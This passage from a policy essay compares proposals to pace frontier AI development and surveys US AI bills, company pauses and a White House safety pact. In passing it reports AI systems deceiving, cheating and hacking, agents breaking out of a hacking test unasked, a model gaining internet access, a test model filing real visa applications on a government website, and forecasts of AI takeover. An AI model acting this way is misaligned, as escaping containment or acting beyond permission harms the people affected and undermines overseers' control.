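The Institute for Progress found three claims in the letter: that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. Only the first had much measurable support in August.

That support came mostly from AI systems' growing skill at software. At Anthropic, models sped up AI training more than humans did when given the same amount of time. They were also getting better at open-ended problems that require choosing which experiments to try. METR's simple forecast was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, four years later than company leaders expected. However, the research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up in its own tests of AI models. Training data might also run short, and models that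 excel at mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, might not do as well at messier work.

In November METR provided some of the missing evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Later that month it reported that the length of the software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months the Institute had cited.

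These findings largely answer the doubt raised by Epoch AI's tests, at least for one company. They leave open whether AI can take over all of research, and outsiders can't fully check them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some people have gone much further than METR. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His forecast is about how AI systems would behave, which METR did not measure.

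The claim about danger depends more on reasoning. Automated research could bring forward hazards that people would otherwise have years to prepare for, and it could leave humans understanding less of what their systems do. The Institute asks readers to imagine a jump in cyberattacks like Claude Mythos's every week, or every day. It also concedes that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because each new advance is harder to find. METR's findings weaken that reassurance but don't remove it, since a doubled pace is still far slower than weekly jumps of that size.

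Nobody has tried pacing, so the claim that it is a good response is the hardest to test. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on how much researchers learn from it, and that may be rising. Amodei thinks the slowdown some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. AI agents also speed up safety research. If so, a month of delay improves safety more now than it did three years ago, but everyone else also loses more, because AI now does more useful work for them.

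### Four designs

In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve. Opponents therefore attack things that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that might never appear. At least four pacing proposals are now specific enough to compare.

| | Institute for Progress | Amodei | Plan A | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
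| Trigger | Automated research crosses a risk threshold | Each much more capable model, and set capability levels | A deal between the US and China | A treaty, as soon as governments can agree one |
| What it limits | The riskiest automated research | Use of a new model for AI research; training or release without matching safety work | How capable AI may become, by controlling nearly all AI chips | Frontier training and large stocks of chips |
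| Who enforces it | Nobody yet; CAISI would write guidelines | A government agency, with evaluators inside companies | American and Chinese inspectors in each other's data centres | Governments, with international monitoring |
| What ends it | Safety research or defences that make the work acceptable | Each wait expires; a block ends when safety catches up | Strong evidence that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040 | Scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe, with public support |

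The Institute for Progress proposes risk thresholds that would prompt companies to move people and computing power to safer work. It hopes the thresholds will help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who thinks AI will never get near a threshold loses nothing by agreeing to it.

This is a clever way to get round a disagreement about forecasts, and the principle isn't new. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if tests found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But nobody has set the thresholds. The Institute's guidelines would also be voluntary and aim to keep the companies commercially viable. A company in a close race could reasonably expect to argue its way out of following them.

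Amodei's proposal would have more legal force. In September he proposed three steps: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these into principles for a law. The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. It would also impose a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

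Lifland supports the evaluators and the waiting period but objects to relying on safety thresholds, because scientists still assess these risks so poorly that every decision would be contested. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. If a company uses 60 units of computing power for research and 40 for customers, a cap of 30 would halve its research and free 30 units for customers or safety work. The Institute for Progress wants something similar after a company crosses its threshold, so a progress think tank and one of the most worried groups in AI differ here mainly over when such limits should start. Both proposals need a way to tell research from ordinary use, which is difficult when the researchers are AI agents running on the same chips.

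### Plan A and the case for a halt

In July 2026 Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, published a year-by-year scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation and says superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains how the plan works in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

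The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is possible because few companies can design them and few factories can make them. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The group estimates that they would find 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling that rose at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the best human experts and spend several years using those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to align anything smarter.

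The plan has a deadline because delay is also dangerous. Treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips also improve, and once a university laboratory can train a dangerous system, nobody can monitor every laboratory. A country could also use hidden chips for a secret project. A job that would take all of a country's chips a month would take 1.5% of them about five and a half years, and the group thinks a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to get dangerously far ahead.

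In an interview published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo proposed adding a rule that if the deal collapsed, computing power built under it should be destroyed, for instance through kill switches that the rival controls. Each country would then have less to gain from walking out. But this is a lot to ask of each government, which would have to let its main competitor install a way to disable much of its economy.

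People who want a halt think that even this is too risky. One proposal is for governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use it. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed limit on owning AI chips has the same aim. A public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that companies could build it safely and the public strongly supported it. Supporters of a halt argue that researchers are not on track to solve alignment in time, and that even someone who doubts this might want a halt to prevent terrorism or a war over AI.

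Of the proposed designs, a halt is the easiest to describe but would be the hardest to end. Biologists ended their pause in 1975 by agreeing on containment rules, which they later relaxed as they found little danger. Nobody knows what rules would contain a superintelligence, and researchers would be less likely to find out if a halt stopped them from studying the systems closest to it. Plan A handles this problem better because it keeps very capable systems running under guard, though it depends on those safeguards working.

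### How fast a slow plan could go

Several of these proposals would allow faster progress than today's. The Institute for Progress says paced research might still involve "much faster" improvement than now, since it only wants to prevent daily jumps like the one in cyberattacks. Amodei writes that under his plan "progress will still seem fast". By METR's November figure, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold a year. At half that pace it would grow about threefold, roughly the rate the Institute described in August as exponential growth.

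Alexander makes the boldest version of this argument. In Plan A, AI systems as good as the best human experts produce double-digit and then triple-digit growth, and cures for cancer arrive by 2035. He tells Cowen and Andreessen that this "slow" world would grow much faster than the fast one they imagine, and that people call it slow only in comparison with an uncontrolled explosion in AI capabilities. He adds that if AI turns out to be modest, he is wrong about everything and none of it matters much.

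Plan A would fail the Institute for Progress's test of being worth having even if the danger never came. If AI turned out to be ordinary, the United States and China would still have put inspectors in every large data centre and taken control of the chip industry. That would place a heavy burden on a useful technology and give two governments a great deal of power. The plan may still be right if the danger is as large as Plan A claims, but a progress advocate who doubts that has no other reason to want it.

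A waiting period does much better on this point, as a simplified example shows. While a company waits, it does its research with the old model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it:

delay per model = length of wait × (1 − 1/speed-up)

Here the speed-up is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. The formula holds as long as the company doesn't finish the next model before the wait ends.

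| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule causes almost no delay if AI barely helps with research, but if each model makes research ten times faster, it delays the next model by nearly the whole waiting period. People who disagree about how much AI will speed up research can therefore accept the same rule. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe, though an agency would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable.

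The delays are short, though, compared with the many years Lifland wants. In a far more detailed simulation, Lifland's group found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the rule to every small improvement starting in January 2027.

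### How progress writers have replied

Dean Ball, who told Wiblin that governments should mostly wait until threats were well defined, signed the July letter. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI, but that people need a plan for doing so and that failing to make one "would be negligent". This is consistent with his earlier position, which allowed for measures that would help in almost any future. His signature is also weaker evidence of his views than it looks, because he is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

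Some people with accelerationist sympathies now see pacing as a way to advance AI faster. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Aviation history gives this some support, since airlines grew after flying became safe. Leicht thinks a full pause would be a blunder, because countries would eventually have to resume from a worse position, but he regards pacing as choosing a speed that institutions can handle. He also expects governments to try pacing once enough incidents have frightened them, whatever progress writers think. That gives anyone who dislikes clumsy regulation a reason to help design careful regulation. The Institute for Progress makes the same argument about data centre bans.

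James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, rejects both slowdowns and bans, as does the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Pethokoukis's newsletter has relied on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which all technology speeds up together, so the model gives weak support for speeding up AI alone.

The case against slowing down doesn't depend on that model, however. Rules can outlast the scare that produced them, as some American reactor rules did, and a delay without safety work only postpones the danger. These are strong arguments against a halt with no clear end, but much weaker ones against a 60-day wait that expires automatically. They don't apply to the letter's actual request, which was to build the tools.

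### If China doesn't slow down

Opponents of pacing most often bring up China, and supporters disagree about how to respond. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He would slow down within the lead American companies already have, which he puts at 6 to 12 months, and protect that lead with export controls. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for that, so he wants a deal with China.

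A simplified calculation shows how much room there is. If both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and only the United States slows down, China catches up after

American lead ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed)

Given the Institute for Progress's estimate of the lead, China would catch up in eight months if American companies stopped completely, 16 months if they continued at half speed, and 32 months at three-quarters speed. Chinese companies also learn from American models, so they would probably slow down a little, which would lengthen these times. The China objection therefore rules out a long American halt but not a moderate slowdown lasting a year or two, which is about the amount of extra time Amodei says he wants.

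Any longer delay needs Chinese cooperation. Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares some of the West's worries and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The same reasoning suggests that the United States would be the reluctant partner, and Bessent has said that the Chinese won't pause. Kokotajlo answered in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen.

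The White House and China have taken a small step by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The Institute for Progress suggests that the two governments also use existing talks to write joint guidelines for managing sudden jumps in capability. Neither measure would slow AI development, but a hotline costs little if AI stalls, and officials would badly need it if AI keeps advancing.

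### Antitrust and who sets the pace

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow AI development could look like such an agreement. On 18 September, days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press (2026), they alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

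A serious objection to coordinated pacing is that the companies ahead would stay ahead and newcomers would find it harder to catch up. Amodei wrote that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure customers or smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that a commercial race produces bad results, but he thinks this is a reason to take the decision about pace away from the companies.

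A law would solve much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made a deal with each other. It would also meet Karpf's objection. But if progress advocates who dislike licensing reject both private agreements and public rules, each company decides alone, under pressure from the others, which is the situation the July letter described as the problem.

The White House chose private promises for its September pact. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits resemble Amodei's first step, but the emphasis on pressing ahead differs sharply from his second.

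### The companies' own pauses

OpenAI has since paused training several times, which is a small test of whether one company can slow down alone. It paused training after the July break-in and paused some of its training again for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

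OpenAI's September pause was a response to a problem with a practical fix, and it ended within two weeks. It is good evidence that a company can stop to repair a known fault, but little evidence about whether one would stop because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

Anthropic's delay is closer to that case. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic will also keep each new frontier model out of research on more capable AI for the first 14 days, compared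 with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Lifland's group estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is holding back one large training run while the rest of its research continues. Keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the essays to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

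*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety-related work, which may well matter more than the six-week delay. The Institute for Progress recommends the same shift. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The Institute would object more to the release pause, because it keeps useful AI from customers while research inside the company continues.

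Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company first sold shares to the public, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have judged, as Lifland did, that the delay was too small to matter. A company that delayed by six months would learn much more about what investors will tolerate, and Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

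## What happened when AI bills were debated

Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes. Since 2024, legislators have tried to write rules that AI companies can't drop so easily, and people in both movements have had to decide which laws they would accept. Three states have passed such rules. Congress has debated several bills but enacted none.

### The state laws

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but a successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. New York has passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors of the main federal bill regard SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as closely related to their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

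Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53. The legislation and the technology had both changed in between, so his example can't show which change mattered more.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House considered a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. More than 30 California legislators from both parties objected, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). The provision did not become law. That November Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", and a month later he signed an executive order calling for a national framework. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that preemption will still take a deal between the parties.

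Progress advocates have a good reason to want national AI rules. A company that trains a single model for the whole country can't easily obey 50 sets of rules about how to train it. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, warns that contradictory rules could force companies to make separate products or leave some states. Ball has written a draft statute that would set national rules for developers but let states regulate how people use AI and keep their ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws. Many AI risk advocates would like national rules too, but state laws are the only binding ones they have, and they don't want to give those up for a promise of national ones.

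In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override the three state frontier laws.

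The draft drew objections from several sides. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption of state laws. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft "disastrous" for consumers, workers and children in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry disliked the audits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but was "net-negative as written" because of the preemption.

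Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which bars new state obligations on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises three objections to the narrower version. Its preemption has no end date, whereas the draft's would have lasted three years. Its wording might also override laws that protect patients and consumers. And it would take effect immediately, although the private firms meant to check AI companies would take years to set up. Commerce would have 180 days just to write the rules for licensing those firms. The effect on existing state laws is also unclear, because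 the sponsors' summary says the clause bars "new" obligations but lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tier below it. The bill counts money over the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
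| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the safety plan and other safeguards are good enough |

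The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident don't require harm to anyone. The July break-in would probably have counted, because the list includes loss of control.

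Fines can reach $1 million a day for each violation. A developer that barely qualifies as very large has about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a violation that lasted all year could cost it more than a fifth of that. Filing a report one day late would cost it at most $1 million, or about 0.06% of its annual revenue.

The verifiers resemble the private engineers at Underwriters Laboratories, Crawford's favourite model, but they need a government licence. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed a system of competing, licensed private regulators. King thinks competition will reward competent verifiers, but each developer chooses and pays its own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. As safeguards, the bill lets Commerce revoke licences and gives Congress a yearly report on whether the verifiers are still independent.

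The verifier's standard is harder to apply than it looks. A company's safety measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a simplified example, a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year. A 1% chance of a $1 billion accident has an expected cost of only $10 million, so the model passes easily. Suppose it also carries a small chance of killing all 340 million Americans, whose lives are worth $10 million each by the usual official valuation. The benefits then outweigh the risk only if

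chance of disaster < $10 billion ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 340,000

A verifier would therefore have to tell a chance of one in a million from one in 100,000, and nobody knows how to do that for AI. In practice, verifiers would probably judge whether a company had followed good procedures, which is useful but gives less assurance than the standard implies.

King supports the bill but wants to close two loopholes. A company that spends $10 billion on research before it sells anything would escape the top tier, because that tier also requires revenue. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing might fall outside the law.

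### The power to stop a model

Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, proposed an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, but the administration backed away from it. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a special licence to distribute its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world or to share them with anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Anthropic couldn't separate out those users in time, so it cut off every customer.

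Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called this worse than the licensing system they had warned against. In Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, they argued that a drug company at least knows what it has to prove. They wanted Congress to write "a balanced statutory framework", with clear standards and civilian officials in charge. Ball made a similar comparison in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, imagining a country that goes within weeks from hardly regulating drugs to banning one indefinitely without making clear what the company should fix.

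The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

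AI risk advocates would get a legal way to stop a dangerous model, and progress advocates would get to restrict a power that the government had already used without limits. Neither side's reason for wanting this depends on how fast AI improves. The protection would not be complete, because officials could give a different justification, such as national security, and use export controls again.

Anthropic had itself asked for such a power days before the June order, when, according to Out of Control, it called on governments to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Chilson and Thierer predicted that the company would eventually suggest replacing the export controls with licensing before release, which they oppose. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are not a form of licensing, because a developer could release a model without asking permission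 first.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department decide which models are powerful enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events, including a model trying to evade human control, a credible attempt to steal a model, and a model speeding up AI research without being asked. Developers would also have to report incidents that only luck prevented. If the danger was ongoing, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours.

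Whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in depends on the bill's definitions. The bill exempts some behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, but nobody had asked them to break out of it, so the company would probably have had to report the break-in, though its lawyers might have disagreed.

The bill protects the reports so that developers risk less by being honest. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer, and no government could use one to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting rules or prevent harm. The public would have no right to see the reports. A victim could still sue using evidence from other sources.

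*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Nathaniel Moran's office, quotes two groups from the AI risk side in support, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. The AI Policy Network's president liked that the bill would inform the government "without dictating how companies innovate", wording that a progress advocate could also have used. Fist and colleagues, of the Institute for Progress, think that Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and a 2025 whistleblower protection bill would together be effective at getting information from companies.

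### Who has supported which provision

The table shows positions that organisations or their staff have stated publicly. The first three organisations lean toward progress and the other four toward AI safety. A blank means that the organisation did not address that provision in its statements on these bills, not that it is neutral.

| Organisation | Published safety plans | Incident reports | Whistleblower protection | Liability | Approval before release |
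|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | Wants a law | Wants a law | Wants a law | | |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Supports | Supports | | | Wants officials to step in only for imminent danger |
| Abundance Institute | | | | | Opposes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | | | Wants it added to the FRONTIER Act | | Questions leaving the decision to developers |
| Alliance for Secure AI | | Supports | | | |
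| AI Policy Network | | Supports | | | |
| Secure AI Now | | | | | Wants federal standards that apply before release |

Several other safety groups praised the FRONTIER Act as a whole without taking a position on each part. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "very much a step in the right direction", and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress not to override state laws until the federal replacements were ready.

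Not all progress writers support the bill. Nine days after its sponsors introduced it, James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, accused an "AI safety establishment" of already preparing to make anyone who wants to build get permission first.

### Why transparency drew wider support

People can support a reporting rule without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Those who think the fears are exaggerated can expect the reports to confirm that, while those who are frightened can expect early warning. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from the same facts. The costs also fall on a few rich companies, which is why Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the FRONTIER Act for leaving "the rest of the ecosystem alone".

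Approval before release is different because somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough, and the two movements disagree about that. It also has an obvious downside when an official says no, as Anthropic's customers found out in June. The best-known attempt is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, which would have put the Energy Department in charge of approval, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Daniel Ho of Stanford said of that approach that testing before release is important, but that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

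Liability has had even less attention. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on 7 October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, but none of the organisations in the table took a position on liability in these statements. One likely reason is that lawsuits work better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters AI risk advocates fear most, which might leave nobody to sue or no company able to pay. Liability also discourages candour, because a company that expects its incident report to appear in court will write as little as it can. Moran's bill shields the reports for this reason.

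Both sides support transparency, partly because it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. The Institute for Progress treated the FRONTIER Act's broader provisions as outside the scope of its report. It also opposed any law that would force companies to publish how far they have automated their research, preferring that employees push for voluntary disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a company with a strong incentive to release a risky model shouldn't decide whether the model's benefits justify the risk. Transparency reports might eventually bring the two sides closer on who should decide, but they could also give each side new evidence for what it already believed.

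### Drafting, timing and allies

Inferring people's deeper beliefs from their positions on these bills is risky. Within weeks, Bullock went from calling the June draft "net-negative" to calling its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His views on AI risk presumably hadn't changed much in that time, but the bill had been redrafted.

Timing also mattered. The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Erin Houchin, one of its Republican sponsors, cited the incident in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. Support for rules can also fade quickly. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, when safety was at the top of the agenda, but by the time CSIS published *Toward a Federal Framework*,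 the federal government was fighting state rules.

Alliances also make it hard to infer a group's motives from its position on a bill. The June draft's critics, who included AI safety groups, a consumer organisation and hundreds of state legislators, had quite different reasons. A group that joined them may have cared about catastrophic risk, states' rights or staying on good terms with the others. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors were also a mixed group. Scott Franklin, a Republican, liked that it spared startups from red tape, while the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Trahan's office collected the praise for the bill, so its release is little guide to how many groups disliked it.

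Above all, hardly any legislator has had to choose. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. It is easy to support a bill that may never get a vote, and Bullock himself thought that passing the FRONTIER Act would be "a pretty heavy lift".

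Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour light rules. If he is right, some AI risk advocates will back weak bills next year because only those can pass, and the two movements will look closer than they are.

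### The pact at the White House

Meanwhile, the White House sought voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results.

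Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord's text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

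The pact most resembles the FRONTIER Act in its use of an outside auditor. But under the bill, the auditor's report would be public, with some redactions, and a company that broke the rules would face fines. The pact relies instead on each company's board and reputation. An accelerationist could sign it to avoid regulation and an AI risk advocate could sign it to get audits started early, so the signatories may not want the same thing.

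The White House demanded incident reports afterwards. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website because the practice form had failed to load. The department processed none of them. Hoefer recounts that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training. The administration had adopted the same requirement as the two bills, but without a law that defines an incident or punishes a company for hiding one.

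### Scott Wiener

California state senator Scott Wiener is the best example of a politician who supports both agendas. He has written laws on housing reform, a central cause of the abundance movement, and he led the work on SB 53.

He now wants much more than transparency on AI. In September he joined four legislators from New York and Illinois in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked the AI companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, and to keep it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They turned to the companies because AI was moving faster than governments, but said they still wanted laws.

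Someone can consistently believe that cities block too many homes and that AI companies take too many risks, because the harm from a new apartment block is small and local, while the harm from an uncontrolled AI system might not be. Crawford and Collier both say they want each technology judged separately.

Wiener's record is much weaker evidence that the two movements can agree. He came to AI from the housing side of the abundance movement, which has no settled position on AI, and many people in progress studies would reject his call for pacing. His housing laws also did not require him to give up anything on AI. A bill that gave data centres the fast approval reformers want for homes would be a harder choice, because the same data centre could serve hospitals and speed up the research he wants companies to slow.

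## Funders, alliances and voters

To get a joint agenda through Congress, the two movements would need more than one politician like Scott Wiener. They would also need donors who fund both causes, organisations that work on both, and voters who care enough about both to reward politicians for it. The donors and a few of the organisations exist, but there is much less evidence of the voters.

### One funder with two budgets

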